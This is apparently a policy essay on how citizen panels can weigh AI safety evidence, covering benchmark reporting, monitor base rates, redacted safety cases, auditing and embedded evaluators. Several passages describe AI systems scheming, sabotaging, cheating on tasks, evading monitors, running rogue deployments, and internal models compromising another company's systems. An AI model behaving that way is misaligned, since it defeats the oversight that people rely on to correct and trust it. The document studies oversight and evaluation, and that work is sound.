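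Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of them graded each test separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one company, and seven were not met by any company, even partially. These reports date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time. OpenAI's card for Astra is better on some points, such as giving scores with and without refusals, but it includes no sample question from the tacit knowledge test.

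The most useful items for a lay panel, with cases that show why, are these:

| What members need | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A sample question, with dangerous details removed | Anthropic reported on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing one, so readers could not tell whether they tested recall or planning. |
| The scoring rule | Astra scores 63% or 90% depending on how the testers count refusals. |
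| The exact version and which safeguards were on | GPT-6.2 Astra went from rarely refusing to always refusing within a few weeks. |
| What the testers did to bring out the model's abilities | None of the three 2025 reports gave full details. |
| The number of runs and the margin of error | Google gave a margin of error for its virology test; OpenAI and Anthropic did not give one for theirs. |
| How human experts did | Google left this out. With expert scores added, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level on the rest. |
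| What result would have changed the company's conclusion | None of the three reports said. |

Few of these items would help an attacker. If an item would, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company omit it from the report, give it to an independent body and include that body's statement instead.

Newer proposals extend the list. Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to state what a result doesn't cover, including differences between the test and real use. They also point out that companies claiming a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts typically withhold the prompts and don't explain why 94% is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each finding be published with the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change. Findings could lapse quickly, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out eleven weeks after the one for Astra.

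### Putting the numbers into words

Panel members also need figures in a form they can reason with. Psychologists have studied this mainly through medical problems. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students 15 problems of the kind a doctor faces when a patient tests positive for a rare disease. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages, and 46% of the time when the same facts were given as natural frequencies, which are counts such as "8 out of every 1,000 women". *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) pooled 35 articles and found a smaller improvement, from 4% to 24%. Counts help a lot, but about three-quarters of people still get such problems wrong even with counts.

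Panel members need counts to combine several failure rates, but percentages are probably enough for reading a single rate. In *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, Woloshin and Schwartz (2011) tested several formats on nearly 3,000 American adults who were reading about drugs, and percentages worked at least as well as counts out of 1,000.

A panel would have to combine several results to interpret a monitor's flags. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's actions are seriously wrong, and that its monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of harmless actions. Of every 10,000 actions, 10 are seriously wrong, and the monitor catches 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9 in 109 flags are correct, although many people would assume that most are. A panel that hears of 34 serious flags should ask how many of them a person has checked.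 OpenAI says that its monitor's top severity level has so far gone off only by mistake or in artificial tests.

Panels should see both absolute and relative changes. "53% fewer serious flags" and "6 in 10,000 tasks instead of 13" describe the same result, but the first sounds much more impressive.

None of these studies used AI test results or citizen panels. Testing two or three versions of a summary on ordinary readers before a panel meets would be cheap.

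### Which questions a total can answer

An aggregate score can show whether a model passed a stated threshold if the company set the threshold and scoring rule before running the test. A model that beats experts on questions it has never seen probably has the ability, and a panel could reasonably demand stronger safeguards on that basis alone. A model that falls short may lack the ability, but it may also have refused or held back, or its testers may have been rushed, so a low score alone is a poor reason to relax a safeguard.

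Totals can also show change over time, if the testers run the old and new models on the same test in the same way. OpenAI did this with Astra and Sol, and flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the two models were equally prone to it, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The gap remains when OpenAI leaves out the cases where either model showed signs of noticing the test. A more serious doubt is that OpenAI judged misbehaviour partly from the models' written reasoning and found Astra's less revealing than Sol's, so some of the apparent improvement may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

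Changing the test can also create or erase a trend. Reed and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one right answer. When SecureBio later required every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If a test can no longer distinguish between good models, flat scores on it are not evidence that progress has stopped. The easier version had probably reached that point, and OpenAI suspects that its tacit knowledge test has too.

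A panel can't judge from totals alone whether a model is safe enough to release. A count of 34 flags doesn't show what harm the flagged behavior would have caused, whether the company has fixed its causes, or how often it would occur among customers whose work differs from that of OpenAI's engineers. Whether 6 serious flags in 10,000 tasks is tolerable for a coding assistant also depends partly on values, which is a good reason to ask citizens. To decide, they would need to know what the model did in those cases and why the company thinks its safeguards would contain the damage.

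## How much does a redacted safety case still tell its reader?

A safety case should give a panel the information that totals leave out, because it includes the company's reasoning as well as the results. But a company often redacts parts of the document before publishing it, and how much the panel loses depends on which part of the reasoning is removed.

### What a deletion does

A safety case has four kinds of parts. The claim is what the company wants readers to accept. The evidence is the tests and records behind the claim, and the argument explains why they support it. The assumptions are conditions the company takes for granted, and the case holds only if they are true. Here is a very short case for the virus example, with invented details.

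| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing the model for public chat will not help novices make the virus. |
| Evidence | In a trial, 40 novices with the model and 40 without it attempted three difficult laboratory steps on a harmless substitute. Two people in each group succeeded. |
| Argument | Anyone making the virus must get through those three steps. The model did not help novices with them, so it would not help novices make the virus. |
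| Assumptions | The novices in the trial resemble the people who would try this. The filter that was on during the trial stays on for every customer. |

If the company blacks out the trial results, readers lose the numbers but can still see that the argument depends entirely on how novices did at three laboratory steps. They can ask an intermediary who has read the results how many people took part and whether the two groups really did equally well. The intermediary can answer without revealing any chemistry.

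Deleting part of the argument does more damage. The company might remove the sentence saying that everyone must get through the three steps, because it names them. Readers would then have a result and a conclusion with nothing to connect them. Many would assume the connection without noticing that it is the weakest point in the case, since a novice might pay somebody else to do one of the steps. An intermediary can confirm that the missing sentence exists, but the panel is there to judge whether it is convincing. It is better to black out only the names of the steps.

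A missing assumption is the hardest omission to notice, because the remaining text still reads as a complete argument. If the company deletes the line about the filter, the case appears to cover every version of the model. The panel might approve it, and the company might later sell an unfiltered version to research firms. Members could not tell from their copy that their approval had never covered that version.

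Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, rank doubts in a similar way. They advise developers to deal first with doubts about a reasoning step, because these can undo the logic of the whole case. They also calculated how small doubts add up in a fragment of a case about cyberattacks, which had seven parts that all had to be true. They treated the parts as independent, so confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each part. To be 95% sure of the whole, a reader needs to be 99.3% sure of each part.

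The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much a redaction lowers confidence. If a reader is 99.3% sure of each of six parts but only 90% sure of the hidden seventh, confidence in the whole falls to about 86%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn against treating such figures as absolute, because the inputs are largely guesswork, but consider the figures useful for "what if" comparisons like this one. The loss would be smaller if several separate lines of evidence supported the same claim.

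### Five redactions in a real report

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has compared the full and public versions of a real safety case, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in early 2026. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

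Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4.6 has four main claims. The company's usual training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of its own. Its tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6. The model could hardly have hidden such goals from those tests. Finally, the model's limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans would make it very hard for it to do ambitious harm under the company's monitoring.

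In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft of an internal review. It also answered more than two dozen questions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the staff who had read this material applied four tests to the redactions.

| Test | What METR asked | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked by a footnote |
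| Justification | Do the reasons that Anthropic gives in public hold up? | Yes, though one label should be more precise |
| Balance | Are the cuts a reasonable compromise between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency? | Publishing any of the five would cost Anthropic something without much improving public understanding, but some of the information in one passage could come out at little cost |
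| Materiality | Do the hidden passages bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | They had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Anthropic labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted these labels, although it noted that one of the four passages contains no intellectual property and is only commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for the fifth redaction, which METR would have labelled "public safety and operational security reasons". Given that correction, a panel would ask whether part of the passage could be released later.

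METR judged whether the hidden text was material by asking whether it affected METR's own disagreements with Anthropic, which is a narrower test than a panel needs. A panel member with a different concern would want someone to reread the five passages with that concern in mind.

Without METR, a reader would know very little about what was redacted. At one point Anthropic argues that the model's ordinary mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, suggest it is too unreliable to conceal a goal through many tests. A footnote then reads "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection." The missing text could be another example, a statistic or an exception.

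Redacted passages do sometimes matter. METR first used the four tests in October 2025, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Two sets of redacted details affected its assessment: how much more computing had gone into training Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the details secret, but recommended summarizing them. The final public version mentions that Anthropic shared an estimate of the increase in computing, and describes some of the differences between the two models. The public still can't check the estimate.

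With Opus 4.6, most of METR's objections were to things that anyone could read. For example, Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not work as an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them believed that it could do so within three months, even with better tools. But the system card for Opus 4.6 reports that three had first thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them, which a panel member with no technical training could also have suspected.

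METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said its confidence depended partly on evidence from outside the report, namely that the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Answers that nobody redacted

The five redactions covered only a small part of what Anthropic told METR but not the public. METR softened or dropped several objections after Anthropic answered them privately, and those answers are not in any version of the report.

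The clearest example concerns training, where models learn partly by trial and error in "environments", practice tasks with a scoring rule. To check whether any environment rewarded seeking power or pursuing open-ended goals in the outside world, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, examine each one and rate it from 0 to 100. None scored above 18. The result in the public report excludes "a small minority of environments where the grader failed to run".

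METR at first rated the lack of information here as a significant issue. It downgraded the issue to a minor one after Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of environments, that staff had done a basic check of those by hand, and that Anthropic had run further scans. Anthropic had left out the 4% figure, but it was evidently safe to publish, because METR printed it in a review that Anthropic had first checked for sensitive information.

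METR dropped two other objections completely. It had asked why Opus 4.6 refuses to help with safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic's explanation satisfied METR, but METR's review doesn't include it. METR had also asked whether the model's written reasoning mentions cheating when the model cheats on impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that it generally does. METR had dropped a third objection the same way in its review of the February draft, but Anthropic later added its answer to that objection to the report.

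Some of the private answers weakened Anthropic's case. Anthropic argues publicly that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good record to be reassuring. After hearing privately how the scale and training had changed, METR thought the models might differ too much for that. METR reworded this objection during Anthropic's publication review to reveal less about the changes. Anthropic also admitted to problems with one experiment, which had probably made the model look better at secretly completing a forbidden task than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

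Readers of the report can see where a passage was redacted, but not where Anthropic left out an answer from the start. METR says it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out each piece of private information. The four tests can therefore detect excessive redaction, but not information that a company never wrote down. If panels relied on those tests alone, companies would have a reason to keep awkward details out of their drafts. An evidence inventory would make such omissions easier to spot.

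METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a more extreme example. It covers another Anthropic report's section on whether the company's models could automate research. METR had no redactions to comment on, yet the section relies heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the same survey of 16 staff.

Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, METR learned that one of the five people who had changed their answers never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant problem and expected Anthropic to correct the text. The form also had no option lower than "<50% chance", so every participant could have put the odds at 40% and still counted as a "no". METR found the evidence inadequate to conclude that the risk was very low, but it agreed with that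 conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research.

In this case even an unredacted text would have misled a panel, and an outsider found the error only by asking questions. Outside review is not automatic either. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 report and did not use it.

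### Saying what is missing

Reviewers can learn a lot from a published argument even when they get almost no private answers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examined a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stephen Barrett also led the 2025 paper on confidence, so the two share an approach. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

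DeepMind's case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough to meet both conditions.

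The reviewers found serious gaps in this reasoning. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a research group or all of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees. They also thought that an accident could do severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers because it had privileged access and ordinary controls failed. The reviewers judged that the tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

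These criticisms are somewhat harsh for a document that may have been exploratory research. The reviewers say they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe to counter the developer's bias. But they found these problems because DeepMind published its argument. If it had published only the test results, nobody outside the company could have raised the CrowdStrike example against it.

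The reviewers couldn't tell whether the missing pieces existed. DeepMind had cited "threat modelling and examples" for its claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found neither in the paper. DeepMind might have had a thorough analysis that it chose not to publish, or no analysis at all. The reviewers were equally unsure whether it had a list of hazards or a description of where the model would be used.

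Their main advice on secrecy is therefore that a developer with good reasons to withhold evidence should state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outside reviewers see it under controlled conditions. They say the developer might reasonably hold back material such as the layout of internal systems and the details of how a monitor works. They want the argument's structure, assumptions, limitations and thresholds to be public, along with at least part of the evidence. The worst safety case, in their view, is one that "silently depends on unavailable private material".

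In the virus example, a redaction that followed this advice might read as follows (the wording is an illustration):

> The results of a trial with novices have been withheld. They are the only evidence that the model does not help people through the three steps, so the claim would fail if they showed otherwise. An outside reviewer has read them.

Telling a panel that the withheld text is essential gives away nothing useful to somebody who wants to make a virus. Anthropic's footnote gave only a reason for secrecy. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* marks one entire appendix as redacted and omits its title, so readers can't tell its subject from the list.

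The weak point of the advice is that the developer would write the description. A company could play down a damaging result or describe a minor test as decisive. Somebody who has read the hidden text would have to check the description against it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, contains a brief statement of that kind about redactions.

### Shorter versions for busy readers

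Even an unredacted safety case may be too long for a panel. Barrett, Fox and colleagues consider what to give executives and officials who must approve a model but have little technical background. They suggest a diagram that rates at least four things separately: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of agreement among outside experts, and overall confidence as a number. In their example, overall confidence is low, which they expect to prompt questions. They also mention a "safety-case on a page", and warn that a shortened version must stay true to the original.

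They would add a "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator explains in the first person why they believe their judgement is sound, which doubts they explored and what evidence could have proved them wrong. A panel could then question the evaluator about it. The paper also recommends testing any such summary in randomised trials with its intended readers, and keeping the people who designed it out of the feedback rounds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues did not run such a trial on their own diagram.

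When some of the evidence is secret, a diagram of ratings might show panel members that the evidence rates highly without showing that half of it is hidden, or which claim the hidden half supports. A one-page version of the argument, with shaded boxes where parts are withheld, would probably serve them better. The page should also include the assumptions, even if that leaves room for fewer test results.

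The rules for hazardous industrial plants are an older example of giving the public a short version of a confidential document. The European Union's Seveso III Directive applies to more than 11,000 installations, by EU Reporter's count, and operators of the sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must write a safety report that members of the public can ask to see. The public authority decides whether to keep parts of the report confidential, either because the operator asks or because the authorities see a need, and it must approve the redacted version. That version may be a non-technical summary, but it must include at least general information on the major-accident hazards and their possible effects on health and the environment.

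Seveso is stricter than the American state laws on AI in two ways. A public authority that holds the full report decides what the operator may keep secret, and the law sets a minimum for what the public must still learn. But a Seveso summary need not explain why the operator thinks an accident is unlikely. It suits people who live near a plant and want to know what could happen to them, while the authority judges the plant's safety from the full report. A panel reading an AI summary written to the same standard would learn that the model might help somebody make a virus and that many people could die, but not why the company thinks this won't happen.

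There is little evidence on how well the summaries inform people. The European Commission's second report on the directive covers 2019 to 2022, and EU Reporter's account of it lists public information among the remaining challenges, along with inspections and the testing of emergency plans. The Commission relied mainly on submissions from national governments, which can show whether information went out but are a poor guide to whether people living near a chemical plant understood it.

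### Knowing which gaps matter

However good the summary is, panel members will rely on material they have not seen or do not understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way for decision-makers to keep track of these gaps. They worry that companies under time pressure, some using AI to write their documents, will produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody involved really understands.

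Their decision-maker writes a personal statement that separates two ways of relying on a part of the case. "Direct grasp" means the person can reconstruct and defend that part unaided. "Warranted deference" applies when the person can't, and it requires them to know the part's role in the argument and give good reasons for trusting the people who do understand it.

The statement also lists everything the decision-maker does not understand, and whether the decision depends on each item. Gaps that the decision doesn't depend on can stay. For any other gap, the decision-maker must fill it, defer with good reasons or refuse to decide.

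The method adapts easily to redactions. In the virus example, a panel member might not know how the laboratory measured success, and might reasonably leave that to the reviewer. But the decision depends on the trial results, which the member also cannot see, so the panel would need a reason to trust whoever has read them. Members can draw up such a list only if they know what each hidden passage is for, and they can learn that only if the company leaves the argument visible.

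Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also want decision-makers to show they can reason through the case, explain it in their own words, predict what would follow if part of it changed, challenge it, and say how it would have to be revised. Prediction is the most useful of these when evidence is secret, because a panel member can do it without seeing the evidence. A member who can say "if the trial had gone the other way, I would vote against release" understands how the redacted evidence affects the decision.

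The method was designed for a single accountable decision-maker, and each member of a 40-person panel would have a different list of gaps. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have tried it only by playing roles at an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They also devised tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet. An organiser could run a simple version with volunteers before a panel meets, giving each group the same short safety case with a different part blacked out and asking what the case no longer proves. That would also show whether a missing assumption is the hardest deletion to notice, which is only a plausible guess.

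## When is a summary vouched for by a developer or an evaluator enough?

When a company withholds part of a safety case, the panel needs someone who has read that part to describe it. The panel can check very little of this description, called an attested summary. Its value depends mostly on how much the signer saw and what consequences they would face for a false statement.

| Who vouches | What could go wrong | What a false statement would cost |
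|---|---|---|
| The developer | It chooses which records to summarise, and it gains from a good result. | A state fine of at most $1 million, or $3 million for some repeat violations. |
| An evaluator whom the developer pays or admits | It may see only what the developer shows it, and may soften its findings to keep its access. | Its reputation. A harsh but true report could cost it more, because the developer can turn to somebody else. |
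| An evaluator answerable to someone else, such as a regulator, a court or the panel | It may arrive late, lack expertise or lean towards whoever appointed it. | Its job, fee or licence, which somebody other than the developer can take away. |

The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Losing the trust of customers and regulators could cost them far more, but only if somebody discovers the falsehood.

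No lay panel has tested these arrangements on AI. But American government agencies have long vouched to judges for secret evidence, and two well-documented records show how that can go wrong.

### Sworn summaries in a secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the FBI may secretly watch people it suspects of working for a foreign power. Only the government appears before the court, and the judge relies on the government's assurance that the facts in the application are accurate, much as a panel would rely on a summary vouched for by a developer or an evaluator.

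To get those facts right, the FBI has since 2001 required the agent in charge of a case to keep a "Woods file", with a document to support every factual statement in the application. The agent and a supervisor both sign a form confirming that they have checked the statements against the file. Until 2021 an official at headquarters then swore to the whole application, usually without detailed knowledge of the case.

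This procedure failed in a case that the agents knew would attract scrutiny. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI applied four times for permission to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general who independently audits the Justice Department, investigated and told the Senate that the first application contained seven significant inaccuracies and omissions, and that the total had reached 17 by the last (*DOJ OIG FISA Report*, 2019).

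Several of the worst errors were omissions. The applications did not mention that another government agency had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013, or that Page had told that agency about dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The allegation that Page was coordinating with Russia rested entirely on Christopher Steele's reports. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI reason to doubt those reports, but the agents did not tell the department's lawyers.

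An independent reviewer's summary can also need correcting. Horowitz told the Senate that all three renewals left out these doubts, but the corrected text of DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), the report behind his testimony, attributes the omission only to the second and third.

Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had misled the court on purpose, but they could not explain the errors satisfactorily. They had paid too little attention to facts that weakened their case. Staff at an AI company who believe their model is safe could easily make the same mistake.

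Horowitz's auditors selected 29 applications from eight FBI field offices to find out whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI could not find the Woods files for four of them, and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that all of the other 25 applications contained unsupported or apparently wrong statements, each of which agents and supervisors were supposed to have signed for. These applications averaged about 20 problems each, and the worst had about 65.

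The department then reviewed the same 29 applications and told the court about 209 errors. It judged four of them material, and said that none had affected a finding of probable cause, the legal standard for approving surveillance. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) breaks the figures down:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Statement departs from the source document | 93 |
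| Wrong date | 42 |
| Typing error | 38 |
| No supporting document found | 17 |
| Wrong source credited | 15 |
| Material, according to the department | 4 |

The department may well be right about most of these. One error was misquoting "I'll be ready" as "will be ready". The auditors counted another 209 statements that the Woods files did not properly support, but the FBI found support for all of them elsewhere. So the applications were more accurate than the state of the files suggested.

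But the errors the department counted as immaterial included an application's statement that the target had returned from a particular country of concern, when the file placed the trip on a different continent. The office that judged whether the errors mattered also employs the lawyers who draft the applications. Horowitz's office did not judge materiality itself, so its audit does not independently check the department's judgement. The auditors also compared each statement only with its file. They did not look for missing facts, which had done much of the damage in the Page case.

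Earlier internal checks had been weaker still. In 34 reports on 42 applications, reviewers from the FBI and the department noted about 390 problems but deemed none material. About 250 of those came from the FBI's field lawyers. Their results never formally reached the department's lawyers, even though the department was responsible for judging materiality. Field offices also knew in advance which applications the reviewers would check, so they had time to gather documents.

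The department has since changed several of these practices, and a panel could borrow the changes. Its lawyers planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications they would check, and in May 2020 they began looking for omissions. Since July 2021 the case agent, who knows the evidence, has sworn to the application. Similarly, the scientist who ran an AI company's tests would sign a statement that the summary leaves out nothing that would weaken its conclusion. Someone outside the company would then compare a few summaries with the records, without notice.

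### An accident report that no judge read

Judges sometimes have to decide whether evidence is secret without seeing it. The leading U.S. ruling on this is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilians sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

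The Secretary of the Air Force refused to release the report, saying the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing it would seriously hamper national security, and offered the three surviving crew members as witnesses instead. The trial judge asked to read the report in private. When the government refused that as well, the judge treated its negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000.

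The Supreme Court reversed this. It held that a judge must decide whether a claim of secrecy is justified, but need not always read the document to do so. If the circumstances show a reasonable danger that the document would reveal military secrets, the judge should not insist on seeing it, even alone. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should press, but no need is great enough once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The Court doubted the widows' need because they had turned down the offer to question the crew. They later settled for $170,000.

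In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men obtained the declassified report. In its *Herring v. United States* brief, which opposed reopening the case, the Department of Justice accepted that the report gave no details of the secret equipment. The report did name the electronics squadron running the project, and it showed that the mission needed a bomber that could fly at 20,000 feet or above. It also described the repairs the Air Force had required for engine trouble. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal group for journalists, the report attributed the crash to mistakes by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, and showed that the secret project had nothing to do with it.

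One surviving widow and the heirs of the other two sued again, alleging that the Air Force had defrauded the courts, and lost. Because the families accused officials of lying under oath, the appeals court held in *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005) that they had to show that the sworn statements could not be read as true. The Secretary had objected to "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". If "its" meant the airplane, his objection covered the workings of the B-29, which the report did describe. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s.

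The court therefore found that the claim could be read as truthful. It did not need to decide whether the report contained sensitive information about the mission or the equipment, and it noted that it would be hard to know half a century later what would have interested a Soviet spy. The trial judge in the second case also pointed out that officials at the time understood the danger better than anyone looking back.

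The widows may also have lost less than the story suggests. They apparently questioned the surviving crew after the Supreme Court's ruling, and then settled for about three-quarters of the original award. Still, they had to bargain without the most useful document in the case. The Supreme Court saw nothing to suggest that the electronic equipment had caused the accident, so a copy with details of the mission removed might have told them what they needed. The Air Force would also have objected to releasing technical details of the engines, but the government's lawyers later wrote that they knew of no sign that B-29 engine fires, which had caused other crashes, were classified at the time.

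A panel should worry most about how the claim is worded. An official who swears that releasing a report "would be prejudicial" can hardly be wrong, because the statement doesn't identify which passage would do what harm. A panel should ask for a claim that could turn out to be false. In the virus example, "this report is sensitive for reasons of public safety" is too vague, but a second reader could check in an hour whether "page 14 describes how a tester got past the filter, and nothing else in the report would help an attacker."

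Exposure was also slow in both cases. The Page findings came out about three years after the first application, and the accident report became public more than fifty years after the crash. A panel deciding on a model's release could not wait that long, so it needs someone to check the summary before it votes.

### What an auditor takes on trust

An outside evaluator could do that checking, but evaluators also take a lot on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much.

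| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more nonpublic information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
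| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help a lay panel, because a member who cannot assess an auditor's methods can still understand how much the auditor took on trust. At AAL-1, an evaluator who signs a summary is partly repeating what the developer said. The FBI headquarters official who swore to facts supplied by a field office was in the same position. Until AAL-4 exists, no evaluator can assure a panel that the company has not deceived them both. A panel should therefore ask for the audit's level along with its conclusion, and ask which facts the auditor got only from the company.

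*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends ways to keep auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the company, and people moving between company and audit jobs would have to wait before starting. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor. These measures would reduce the pressure on auditors, but the developer would still be paying them. So the paper calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. This body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from the developer.

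The Justice Department's inspector general shows what an evaluator with this kind of independence can do. The office is part of the department but is established by statute, and for the Page report its staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. Its findings embarrassed the FBI, which still agreed to its recommendations. But the office could not compel two outside witnesses to talk, and it later sampled only 29 of the more than 700 applications that eight field offices had submitted over five years.

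### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessment gives evaluators the access an employee has, usually inside the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer should have to give a reason for refusing any request for information. A panel could use a list of those refusals, which is often easier to understand than a list of what the company did show.

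Access alone does not ensure that anyone outside learns the findings. Charnock and colleagues set out four options for public reporting and four for where an evaluator can escalate a serious concern.

| | Weakest | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Nothing about the review | A statement that it took place | A summary report | A detailed report |
| Escalation | No formal procedure | A senior employee responsible for safety | The board or another independent oversight body | A government body |

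They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering the findings and the evidence for them, the main uncertainties, and any advice the developer has not yet followed. The developer would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also state whether any redaction was material. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and to government if that failed. They could also go to a lay panel. A summary report would probably be enough for a panel that could question its author, but members would learn almost nothing from a bare statement that a review took place.

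Two early trials fell well short of this. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

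Embedding carries its own risks. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies might supervise evaluators and limit what they take off site, but both measures would give a company some control over its evaluators. They also want continuous assessments, which would catch changes that a short visit would miss. Evaluators who work beside the same staff for a year may come to share their assumptions, though, so rotating evaluators would help.

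Anthropic and OpenAI's September 2026 pledges go further than the trials, and Anthropic's is for an ongoing arrangement. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support, which doesn't commit them to anything. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would include evaluators inside the labs. Legislation would matter to a panel because a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge just when the evaluators find something serious.

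### What METR accepted in return for access

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows what an evaluator may have to concede when access is voluntary. Between February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one about all four. It concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one that was hard to shut down.

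The companies had no right to approve the public report, and this was an improvement on earlier agreements. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR decided on the conclusions and says it stands by them.

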